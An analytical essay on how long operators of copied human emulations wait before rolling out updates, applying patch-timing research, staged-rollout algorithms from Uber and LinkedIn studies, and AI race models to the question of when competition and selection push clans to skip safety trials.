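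That pace could not last across a whole economy, since it would nearly triple productivity every subjective year. When output doubles monthly, it grows 0.85 percent per subjective year for a kilo-em. Even if updates accounted for all of that growth, a clan that lagged a subjective year behind in everything would trail its rivals' output by less than 1 percent. Fast improvement is more plausible in a single new trade whose operators are still learning how to train for it. In such a trade, waiting a subjective year, which is less than nine hours of real time, could be far too long.

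### Security holes

If attackers know of a flaw that all members of a clan share, every unpatched copy is exposed. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses and perfect an attack, which could then be used on the entire clan. An attacker with one stolen copy could rehearse in private, so the clan might see no failed attempts before the successful one. Bostrom and Shulman think cyberattacks might favour such one-to-many attacks, with much of the expected damage coming from rare and very harmful events.

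To put such a patch into the model, let h be the daily chance of an attack on an unpatched clan and A the cost if the attack succeeds against every copy. For small risks, waiting pays roughly when

p d L > (1 − p) h A T

If an operator would lose 30 days of output to either an attack or a bad patch, and the other numbers are unchanged, it can wait about five days at a daily attack risk of 0.1 percent, or about 12 hours at 1 percent. A trial may itself raise the risk, because anybody who obtains the patched version can compare it with the old one and see what changed. Kilo-em attackers would have 2.7 subjective years to do so for each day the trial lasted.

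System administrators have faced this problem for decades. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) compares two costs that change as a patch ages. The cost of patching is the cost of installing the patch, plus the chance that it is faulty multiplied by the cost of recovery. This falls over time because other people install the patch and report any problems. The cost of not patching is the chance of a breach multiplied by the cost of recovering from one, and it rises as attack tools spread. The administrator should patch as soon as the cost of patching is no greater than the cost of not patching.

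They then looked at 112 security patches for flaws recorded between 1999 and 2001. Vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of them, about 18 percent. Half of the faulty patches went undetected for more than 17 days, and one for 500. Of the 19 replacement patches, three were also faulty. From the shape of the curve, Beattie and colleagues suggested waiting either 10 or 30 days. Administrators still had to estimate their own risk of attack, and the paper cites an experiment in which computers with known holes lasted only days on the internet. The figures are old, but they show that a security patch can easily be a bad update.

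A footnote in the paper adds that the delay would become much less effective if everybody followed the advice. Administrators who wait learn from those who don't, so if all of them wait, nobody learns anything. Canaries avoid this problem because an operator that exposes some of its own copies produces its own evidence. An operator that watches another clan's experience instead depends on that clan not waiting, and what it learns may not apply to a different mind.

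A moderate delay can also lose most of the security benefit of updating while keeping the inconvenience. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) compares update strategies against well-resourced attackers who pursue a target over a long period. Organisations that spent between a week and several months testing each release had the same risk of compromise as those that updated only after a flaw became public. The alternative was to install every release immediately, which the paper describes as unrealistic. For a clan facing such attackers, a month-long trial of every patch could provide almost no protection. A one-hour trial would leave little time for an attack and still give kilo-em canaries six weeks of experience.

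Operators could also avoid some of the conflict by keeping security fixes separate from other changes. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) describes a choice between updating immediately, waiting to test and skipping the update. It notes that companies often cannot get a security fix alone, because vendors may combine it with feature changes. An emulation operator that wrote its own updates could release a narrow fix within the hour and hold back the training changes for a full trial, but one that bought its updates would depend on the seller to separate them.

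Security can also be a reason to wait, since a new release may introduce a vulnerability. At a meeting on software supply chains in July 2025, one participant described delaying vendors' updates by between a day and several weeks, so that the vendor would fix vulnerable releases before customers installed them. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) gives the example of pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, which has a setting for the minimum age of a release. An operator should therefore rush a security patch only if it has some evidence that attackers know about the old vulnerability and that the patch does not introduce a worse one.

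### Copies on different versions

During a trial, updated and old copies have to work together, which can cause trouble even if both versions are sound. Training may change how a copy labels its files, what it assumes a colleague already knows, or when it expects to be consulted. Clans would have more trouble with this than most teams, because their members would be used to colleagues who think exactly as they do.

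The extra cost brings the canary share back into the model. Suppose that each copy works with one randomly chosen partner, and that two partners on different versions each lose a share m of their output. A share 2c(1 − c) of the copies are then in mixed pairs. Staged exposure pays when

p d L > (1 − p) g Y T + 2 c m Y T

If mixed pairs lose 10 percent of their output and 0.1 percent of copies are canaries, the longest worthwhile wait falls only from 7.6 days to 7.5. If half of the copies are canaries, it falls to 30 hours. This lost output is therefore a good reason to keep the trial small and then switch the remaining copies quickly, but not to skip the trial.

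Larger teams make the problem worse. If an operator updates 10 percent of its copies at random, about 65 percent of ten-member teams will contain both versions. The operator could instead update whole teams together, so that 1,000 canaries would make up 100 teams. That would prevent mismatches within teams, though teams on different versions would still have to deal with each other. Updating by team would also provide less independent evidence, since one difficult job could affect all ten members of a team.

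Mixed teams can also mislead the operator. If old copies correct the canaries' mistakes without reporting them, the canaries look better than they are and the old copies look worse. The update then passes its trial, and the operator sees the mistakes only when no old copies remain to correct them.

### How software engineers set the pace

Software companies have turned this choice into algorithms. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a method developed at Uber, the ride-hailing company. One part compares users who have a new feature with users who don't, using a statistical test designed for repeated checking. In the reported trials, the test ran every hour, and the system withdrew the feature if the test detected a significant decline. Another part calculates how many users should get the feature at the next stage.

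Their risk-based version of this second part needs a tolerable loss, a maximum probability of exceeding it, and a prior estimate of the feature's effect. The tolerable loss might be the trips of 1,000 users. At each stage, the algorithm updates its estimate from the data and calculates the largest number of users it can expose while keeping the probability of a greater loss below the maximum. It stops expanding at 50 percent of users. The feature goes to everybody once the test has enough data to detect a decline of a chosen size and has not found one.

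Zhao and colleagues compared this risk-based schedule with simpler ones, running each 200 times with a harmless feature and 200 times with a harmful one. They used a week of real data from a harmless release and simulated the harmful feature by adding a decline of about 5 percent. The "slow" timed schedule exposed 1, 5, 20 and then 50 percent of users on successive days, and the "fast" one exposed 10 percent instead of 5 on the second day. The power-based schedule exposed as many users as the test needed to detect a decline of the chosen size. For the risk-based schedule, the maximum probability of exceeding the loss limit was 10 percent.

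| Schedule | Average hours to detect the harmful feature | Average hours to release the harmless feature fully | Harmful trials that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed, slow | 58 | 67 | 12 percent |
| Timed, fast | 52 | 63 | 22 percent |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14 percent |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12 percent |

The risk-based schedule was the fastest on both counts and exceeded the loss limit no more often than the slow timed one. A cautious release can be quicker than a careless one if the operator reacts to the data. The slow schedule still did well, and Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with timed stages because they are simple and usually safe enough. But because the artificial decline began immediately, the experiment shows how quickly an operator can catch a harm that is visible from the first hour and provides little evidence about one that develops later.

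*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) extends the idea to a loss budget for the whole release. It addresses delay as well as harm, because the benefits lost by launching good features slowly add up at companies that release thousands of them a year. The operator chooses the budget and an acceptable probability of exhausting it. The algorithm also uses prior beliefs about results with and without the update, the number of users available at the next stage and an estimate of how much individual results vary. It measures loss as the total difference between how exposed users did and how they would have done without the update. Nobody can directly observe how they would have done, so the algorithm estimates it from unexposed users.

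The algorithm divides the overall tolerance among the stages. With ten equal stages and a tolerance of 5 percent, each stage may have about a 0.5 percent chance of exhausting the remaining budget. Suppose a clan has 10,000 units left in its budget, and the data so far suggest a 0.5 percent chance that the update will use up more than half a unit per copy at the next stage. The operator can expose 20,000 copies. If better data later reduce that worst case to a twentieth of a unit, it can expose 200,000. The algorithm finds the largest permissible number by solving a quadratic equation. It exposes nobody if no number is safe enough, and half of the users if the risk is negligible. Half is the upper limit because an even split gives the most informative comparison.

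Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each of five patterns of results, with the algorithm set to allow a 5 percent chance that the release would exhaust its budget. In four patterns, this happened only about 1.2 percent of the time, so the algorithm was more cautious than it had to be. In the fifth, the update became more harmful at every stage, and the algorithm exceeded the 5 percent limit because it set each stage's exposure using data from earlier stages, when the harm had been milder. The researchers also simulated a six-stage release from LinkedIn's summary data. The company's data scientists had not set an explicit budget, but their schedule roughly matched one the algorithm produced when it saved part of its budget for later stages.

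The failure in the fifth pattern matters most for emulations. In the million-copy example, the flaw appeared only on the tenth day. An algorithm that exposed more copies after each good day could have reached its 50 percent limit by then, and 200,000 copies would have broken down, compared with 400 in the fixed trial. Responding quickly to good results helps when harm appears early, but it is a serious weakness when harm appears late. To correct for this, an operator could set a minimum period, measured in the canaries' subjective time, before exposure may rise.

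The algorithm of Li and colleagues also assumes that one user's results do not depend on which version other users have, which would often be false for copies that work together. Its 50 percent stage is best for statistics, but it is also when mixed versions cause the most trouble. A clan might do better with a small, long trial than with one that steadily expands to half its members.

Both algorithms leave the most important decision to the operator, who chooses how large a loss to risk and how likely that loss is allowed to be. If a competitor had just released something better, the operator could raise these limits, and either algorithm would then expose more copies sooner, as designed.

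## How a race between operators lowers precautions

A release algorithm takes an operator's tolerance for loss as given, but competition from rivals may raise that tolerance. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors give up to finish first. The model describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but it is also meant to apply to other technology races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage.

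### A race for one prize

In the model, n teams compete. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its own s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

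A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster leaves everybody with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The number µ sets how much ability matters compared with haste. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If µ is 10, teams can differ in ability by up to ten points, so the extra point seldom changes the winner. If µ is 1, a team with no precautions beats any team with full precautions.

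Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is εes/µ.
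- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its project is now more likely by ε to end in disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

The gain and the loss are equal when

s = µ/(en)

This is the equilibrium if µ is less than en. If µ is en or more, no team gains by cutting its precautions, and all of them choose s = 1.

With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose s = 1/5, and the risk is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety and the risk is zero.

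Extra rivals raise the risk because each team expects to lose less by cutting precautions. A small cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ however many rivals it has. But a team with more rivals is less likely to win anyway, so its own recklessness is less likely to matter.

This leaves every team worse off. Two teams with e = 1 and full precautions would each expect a payoff of 0.5. In equilibrium each expects 0.25, and neither can raise its expected payoff by taking more precautions on its own.

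### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team learn its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team expects to win anyway, so skipping precautions would mostly add risk to a victory it already expects. Each team's best choice of safety level is s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. A disaster is therefore likely only when every team is weak, because otherwise a stronger and more careful team wins.

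If every operator's capability is public, only the leader and the runner-up affect the outcome. To overtake a leader with safety s and a capability lead of Δ, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is its enmity toward the leader. The runner-up accepts defeat as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly that much safety, or full safety if its lead is at least e. A leader that is only 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival, with e = 1, chooses a safety level of 0.2.

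The table gives the risk of disaster that the formulas imply.

| µ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

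In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team without this information has to set its precautions for the average race, while an informed team can cut them when it learns that it is weak or that its rival is close behind.

Public knowledge of every team's capability is sometimes safer than private knowledge and sometimes more dangerous. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, it becomes more dangerous once µ, the importance of ability, passes about 1.67. Private knowledge is dangerous mainly when every team is weak, which is rare when µ is large, while public knowledge is dangerous when the top two teams are close, which is less rare. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, adding rivals can reduce the danger, because at least one team is then likely to be strong.

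The best team always wins in this model, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck with a "decisiveness" parameter, which sets how reliably the better performer wins. They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is low, a small lead guarantees little, so close rivals gain less by cutting precautions to get one, and knowing that they are close does less harm.

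They also give a case in which bad information encouraged haste. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so the United States built its own quickly. By 1961, when the United States learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The 2013 model cannot represent this case, because its uninformed teams know that they are uninformed.

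Before a canary trial, an operator may have little idea how much an update will add. After a week of canary output, it has a good estimate. If the update is weaker than the operator had hoped, the private-information result suggests that it will be tempted to cut the rest of the trial short.

### When an observation period is worth skipping

To apply the model to staged exposure, let s = 1 stand for a full observation period and s = 0 for all-at-once deployment. One point of capability is the head start an operator gains by skipping the observation period entirely. If the full period is 30 days, and operators would otherwise have their versions of an update ready up to 30 days apart, µ is 1. Two bitter rivals who know nothing of each other's progress then each observe for 15 days, and five such rivals each observe for six.

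If their dates can differ by 300 days, µ is 10. Skipping a 30-day trial then seldom changes who finishes first, so even five uninformed rivals run it in full. In general, uninformed rivals run the full trial if their dates can differ by at least en times its length, which is 150 days for five bitter rivals and a 30-day trial.

When progress is public and e = 1, the leader's trial lasts as long as its lead, up to the full 30 days. An operator six days ahead watches its canaries for six days. If coming second is only half as bad for its rival, the operator can watch them for twelve days.

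For kilo-ems, which run at 1,000 times human speed, a trial of one subjective year takes less than nine hours of clock time. If their gaps come from something physical, such as hardware deliveries up to 30 days apart, µ is about 82 and the model predicts very little skipping. But gaps that come from thought, such as the time it takes to find a better teaching method, shrink by the same factor as the trial, so running everybody faster doesn't change how much skipping the model predicts.

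This translation makes skipping staged exposure look far more dangerous than it usually would be. In the model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The routine update in the single-operator example had a 1 percent chance of being harmful, and the canaries revealed half of such harms, so skipping that trial raises the chance of harm by only half a percentage point.

A small change to the model allows for this. Let q be the extra chance of harm from skipping the trial, and K the size of the harm as a multiple of the prize. For simplicity, assume that a full trial catches every fault and that each day of it removes an equal share of the risk. A slight cut in the trial still raises the chance of winning by ε/µ, but its expected cost is now εqK/n. Uninformed operators therefore run full trials only if

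µ ≥ en/(qK)

In the original model, qK is 1. If q is 0.005 and the harm is only as large as the prize, two bitter rivals need a µ of at least 400. For a 30-day trial, this means their dates must be able to differ by about 33 years. If the harm is 50 times as large as the prize, they need a µ of only 8, or 240 days for the same trial.

The prediction that operators will rarely skip staged exposure therefore holds when updates are dangerous and operators are competing for a modest prize. It fails when updates are usually harmless and the prize is large, and a lone operator also has the least reason to test such updates.

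Some days of a real trial would also be more useful than others. If the canaries reveal most faults early, an operator that wants to save time would cut the last days first. Competing operators would then still run trials, but the trials would be too short to catch disorders that develop slowly.

### One race or many

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, classify the 2013 model as a static game, in which firms decide once and for all. The model has one prize and one winner, and each competitor chooses its level of safety only once. Clans in a market would instead release updates repeatedly, and an operator that came second one month could come first the next.

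Much of this difference appears in the value of e, the share of the stakes an operator loses by coming second. In the original model, if e is only 0.05, five uninformed rivals run full trials once their dates can differ by a quarter of the trial's length. But a clan with very thin margins could lose almost all of its surplus if a rival cut its prices slightly. Its e is then close to 1, at least until it catches up, and a poor clan may fail before it does.

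*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds. Players earn a share of the market in every round, and the first to finish the last round wins a large prize. Careful players pay for precautions and take W rounds to finish. Reckless players skip precautions and work v times as fast, finishing in W/v rounds, but they risk a disaster that becomes more likely with each reckless round. A third type starts careful and then copies what its opponent did in the previous round. Players tend to imitate those who do better, so successful strategies spread.

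In this model, a disaster takes away the reckless player's gains but does not harm its opponent. The model can therefore be used to test the objection that competition also punishes disasters.

Suppose the prize is near enough to dwarf the income from each round. Two careful players share it. Two reckless players also share it, but they collect it v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − r, where r is the total risk of disaster. The group does better with care if

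r > 1 − 1/v

A reckless player that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, however. Han and colleagues compare how the two strategies do when each meets both kinds of opponent equally often. In units of the prize, and counting by the round, the careful player gets a half from a careful opponent and nothing from a reckless one. The reckless player gets v and v/2, each multiplied by 1 − r. Care spreads only if

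r > 1 − 1/(3v)

If recklessness makes players 1.5 times as fast, care is better for the group when the risk is above 33 percent, but it spreads only when the risk is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, recklessness takes over even though it leaves players worse off on average. At a risk of 75 percent, players who were always reckless made up 81 percent of the simulated population. With five players in each race, care spreads only when the risk is above 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include someone reckless.

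These risks are much higher than the 1 percent risk of a routine update, but small risks add up. If a reckless operator needs 67 rounds to win instead of 100, and each round carries an independent 1 percent chance of a ruinous fault, it has a 49 percent chance of ruin. That is between the two thresholds, so its own losses would not keep recklessness from spreading, though this depends on the whole prize going to whoever is slightly faster. Even if v is barely above 1, care spreads only if the risk exceeds 67 percent.

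When the prize is very distant, the income from each round matters more. In the standard example of Han and colleagues, the prize is worth 10,000 and the market is worth 4 a round. The prize averages 100 a round if the race lasts 100 rounds, but only 0.01 a round if it lasts a million. In the million-round race, all three types of player persist, with careful and conditionally careful players slightly more common than reckless ones, and the threat of being copied helps deter recklessness.

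The race is measured in rounds rather than years, and kilo-ems that complete a round in one subjective week would finish 100 rounds in about 17 hours of clock time. A contest to be the first clan in a new trade would probably resemble the near race, since the first clan to train good workers might fill most of the jobs. Steady improvement in an old trade would look more like the distant race.

Experiments with people fit part of this account. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led participants to choose the unsafe option, and that they chose it less often when the risk to themselves was high. Their general appetite for risk, measured separately, explained little of their choices. The effect of falling behind is closer to the private-information version of the 2013 model, where weak teams gamble, than to the public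 version, where a close second place makes the leader gamble.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game between two companies. The unsafe choice pays more in every round, whatever the other company does, but at the end a company may lose everything it has earned, with a probability that depends on how often it chose the unsafe option. The paper finds that language models follow more extreme policies than humans do. Emulations would presumably play like the people they came from. But a clan that governs itself would have only one person's temperament, so a market of a few large clans could lose much of the diversity that the experiment found among humans.

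### Who suffers when an update fails

A disaster harms everyone in the 2013 model, but only the reckless player in the model of Han and colleagues. A failed update would usually fall between these cases, because the operator's own copies would break down but customers, suppliers and other clans could also suffer.

The risk of a shared disaster can have no effect on whether a competitor tries to move first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to be first with human-level AI, in which rivals decide when to move. If a catastrophe would hurt a country equally whoever caused it, and its rival is willing to go ahead anyway, the catastrophe counts equally against moving first and moving second, so only the advantage of being first affects the country's choice. A breakdown confined to one clan would still affect that clan's choice, because its rivals would escape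 the harm.

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser also adds to the risk, for instance by testing its own version. With two uninformed rivals, e = 1, µ = 1 and a race that the better performer always wins, their formula gives a risk of 50 percent when only the winner's precautions count and 75 percent when both sides' precautions count equally. In the second case, each rival invests less in safety because it controls only half of the safety that protects its prize. Operators whose copies work on the same systems could be in this position.

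*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) tries to separate the effect of competing for a prize from the effect of sharing the danger. In its main scenario, three competing AI labs pass through a dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4 percent. Removing the contest for the prize before removing the effect of shared danger closes more than 90 percent of this gap in risk, but the contest's share depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent in a scenario where the risk at full speed is 25 percent.

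On these figures, making each operator pay for all the harm it causes would help, but much of the haste would remain. The figures are only illustrative, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model would produce the racing speed he had assumed. He also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab, because its rivals slow down less than it does.

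Gan's labs slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their findings at once, since none of them can then get ahead. Clans could slow down in a similar way by sharing every update, but a flaw that affected unrelated minds could then reach all of them. Merging teams, as Armstrong and colleagues advise, has the same drawback. It leaves fewer rivals and less pressure to hurry, but it also puts more copies under one operator's updates. An economy could therefore have longer trials and still suffer larger failures when a trial missed a flaw.

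### Rivals who can slow down and catch up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time, pause, and catch up. Safety advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's.

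The outcome depends on the size of the hazard, which they summarise as a single effective rate.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent restraint fails. That expression is the extra growth in profit that both firms get by racing together instead of keeping pace with safety, so racing pays even when the rival races too.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium. A firm loses growth at that rate when it slows down alone, and the danger it avoids is now worth more.
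- Between the two, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both slowed down. But a leader that slows for a while against a rival that never does gets a payoff of 0.3396, which is 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it gets from racing, and that difference is enough to keep both firms racing.

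Being able to see a rival's conduct can make a long race safer, whereas knowing a rival's ability can make the single race in the 2013 model more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between a firm's internal progress and the moment its rival can see it. In much of the middle range, restraint lasts only if this delay is short, because a firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead before anyone responds. An operator that could prove it was still running its trial would give its competitors less reason to cut theirs, though whether such arrangements would hold is a separate question.

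In this model, the threat of disaster restrains both firms because a disaster would ruin both. If only the hasty clan broke down, the careful clan would gain its customers and might even hope for the breakdown.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, finds that a uniformly higher hazard always shortens the race if stopping removes the danger. If the danger remains after firms stop, a constant hazard cannot halt them, even if it is severe. They hold back only when risk grows as the technology advances. In that case, firms that already face a high risk of ruin have little future left to protect, so they lose little by taking on a bit more risk. Similarly, a clan that expects a competitor to displace it within the month may think it has little to lose from an untested update.

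Whether racing is worthwhile also depends on how much the winner gains over the loser. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race or accept a moratorium, and it assumes a safety level of 0.85 for a country that races, which means a 15 percent risk of disaster. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage. If the countries are evenly matched and a disaster leaves both with nothing, racing is better than a moratorium only when the winner's advantage is more than 0.3, even if racing makes victory certain. Many updates would give an operator a much smaller advantage, but they would also carry much less risk than 15 percent.

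The benefit of a large lead, clear in the 2013 model, also has exceptions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this work, a larger gap lowered the risk when enmity was low but raised it when enmity was high.

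The draft thesis *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) combines the rules of the 2013 race model with a model of economic growth. A large enough lead again lets the leader choose the level of risk that is best for society. With Currie's numbers and an enmity of 0.3, halving that lead cuts the chance of survival from 67 percent to 25 percent.

Currie also finds that competitors race less as they expect to become richer, because further gains then matter less to them than staying alive. In his example, someone might risk a lot to raise their daily income from $5 to $10, but less to raise it from $50 to $100. Hanson forecasts that competition will drive most emulations' wages down towards the cost of their hardware. By Currie's reasoning, clans would then become more willing to gamble on an untested update as they became poorer.

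## When selection favours clans that skip the wait

In the race models, operators choose how cautious to be given the competition they face. Selection could make skipping the wait more common even if no operator changed its policy, as long as clans that deploy every update immediately grow faster than clans that wait.

### Outbid for hardware

Shulman describes this kind of selection in a 2010 paper mainly about "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Many of their advantages come from members' willingness to be deleted. An operator could save a worker at its most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, but an operator could make that gain only once. He expects more from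 training experiments, because their gains accumulate from one template to the next.

When wages barely cover the rent on hardware, a lineage that does slightly more work on the same computer can pay slightly more for it, pricing out less productive emulations that live on their wages. Shulman expects this to push operators into ever bolder experiments, because success would let a clan expand enormously, while falling behind could leave it unable to pay for its own hardware. Because of this pressure, he warns about alterations that risk insanity or changed values. In time, he thinks, the result could be a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless.

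Skipping an observation period would give an operator the same kind of advantage, though usually a smaller one. But a superorganism would not necessarily be the hastiest competitor. Its canaries would let the operator delete them when a trial ended, while ordinary copies might refuse to take part. It might also have more money for trials. Shulman points out that an improved emulation that copied itself without limit would drive wages to subsistence and earn little from the improvement. A superorganism could limit its numbers, keep its prices up and spend the profit on experiments, at least until a rival found something as good.

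But a superorganism would also care less about losing copies. Shulman imagines a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death, whereas a superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies and so would regard the loss as no worse than routine deletion. It might view 400,000 deluded workers the same way if it still had a sound template and could pay for hardware.

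### What competition could remove

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, had already asked what else competition among copied minds might remove. In one of his scenarios, emulations find it cheaper to buy arithmetic, language and even personal decisions from specialist suppliers than to produce them themselves. Those who keep a whole mind are like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, and more efficient competitors gradually displace them. The resulting society could be rich and technologically advanced with nobody conscious in it. In his other scenario, the workers are conscious but do only dull, repetitive work, because humour, love and play no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom offers these scenarios to undermine the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good, not as predictions, and he allows that human-sized minds may turn out to be the most efficient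 kind.

Clans would face similar pressure to skip observation periods, which reduce output every time but prevent a disaster only occasionally. Careful clans could lose in two ways that Bostrom distinguishes. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might keep their numbers while their share of the population shrank because hasty clans grew. Bostrom would call even a shrinking share a disaster, because the growing group would use up resources that could have served better purposes. But a small surviving group would be valuable protection against a correlated failure. If careful clans still ran 0.5 percent of all copies when a flaw disabled everyone else, they could copy themselves onto the idle hardware.

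Careful clans might also give in before rivals displaced them. Bostrom notes that a power that foresaw its decline might abandon early the activities that put it at a competitive disadvantage. If an operator expects to lose its hardware within a year unless it shortens its trials, it has a reason to shorten them today.

In a footnote, Bostrom suggests an early version of the veto by saved copies that he later proposed with Shulman. The alteration takes effect immediately, and a saved copy may reverse it within some interval. A clan would lose less ground to competitors this way than by running a canary trial. But if it altered every working copy at once, the overseers could limit only how long a failure lasted, not how many copies it reached.

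A historical case suggests that selection can override what almost everyone would prefer. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. Farmers therefore tended to win fights over territory, and farming spread although nobody had chosen it for humanity. Assadi thinks a world government or strong coordination among many powers could stop such a process, as could a defensive advantage strong enough to let a community ignore its rivals. A clan that owned its computers instead of renting them might have some of that protection, because rivals could not outbid it for them.

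### A constant lag and a compounding delay

How far hasty clans pull ahead depends on whether an operator can develop the next update while its canaries test the last one. Suppose an update takes three days to develop and raises output by 1 percent. If development continues during trials, the careful clan stays a fixed distance behind its hasty rival, as in the earlier example of weekly improvements.

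If the operator must finish testing each update before starting the next, every wait also delays all later updates. A wait of 0.365 days, which is one subjective year for kilo-em canaries running at 1,000 times human speed, lengthens each cycle from 3 days to 3.365. The clan then completes 8.9 updates in 30 days while a rival that skips the wait completes 10, and the gap keeps growing over time.

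The table compares a careful clan's output with that of a rival that never waits.

| Wait for each update | Output gap if development continues during trials | Updates in 30 days if it stops | Output gap after a year if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.365 days | 0.12 percent, constant | 8.9 | 12 percent, growing |
| 30 days | 9 percent, constant | 0.9 | 67 percent, growing |

A constant gap can still ruin a clan if it exceeds the clan's margin. A clan that spends $98 of every $100 it earns on hardware could survive a gap of 0.12 percent but not one of 9 percent. A compounding delay eventually exceeds any margin. If prices fell as fast as the hasty rivals improved, even the shorter wait would use up the first clan's margin in about eight weeks, while a clan that spent only $25 of every $100 would last more than ten years.

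In training of the kind that Shulman describes, each generation starts from the best copies of the one before. This training doesn't have to stop for trials, because an operator can build the next generation from the canary version straight away and discard the work if the canaries break down. When breakdowns are rare, it will seldom have to discard anything. Delays compound mainly when an improvement depends on the whole clan having the previous one. If new ideas come from a million workers using the latest methods, for example, 1,000 canaries will produce them much more slowly. Delays can therefore compound, but a well-organised operator could probably avoid most of this effect.

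### How many hasty clans would survive

A second invented example includes the risk of skipping the wait. Suppose that skipping it makes a clan 1 percent larger with each update than it would otherwise have been, and that these gains compound. Each update also has an independent probability p of containing a flaw that destroys any clan that deploys it all at once. Suppose, for simplicity, that careful clans catch every such flaw.

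After one update, a hasty clan's expected size, relative to its size if it had waited, is

(1 − p) × 1.01

Hasty clans gain in expected size only if p is below about 0.99 percent. The table shows the results after 1,000 updates, when any surviving hasty clan is about 21,000 times larger than if it had waited.

| Chance that an update is fatal | Chance of surviving 1,000 updates | Expected size relative to waiting |
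|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 37 percent | 7,700 |
| 0.5 percent | 0.7 percent | 140 |
| 0.99 percent | 0.005 percent | 1 |
| 2 percent | about 2 in a billion | 0.00004 |

When the risk is 0.5 percent, more than 99 in every 100 hasty clans are gone by the end, but the few survivors have grown so much that hasty clans as a group have far outgrown careful ones. This weakens the objection that competition also punishes disasters, because a policy can spread even if it ruins nearly every clan that follows it. When the risk is 2 percent, hasty clans shrink by about 1 percent in expectation with every update, so selection favours waiting even without regulation.

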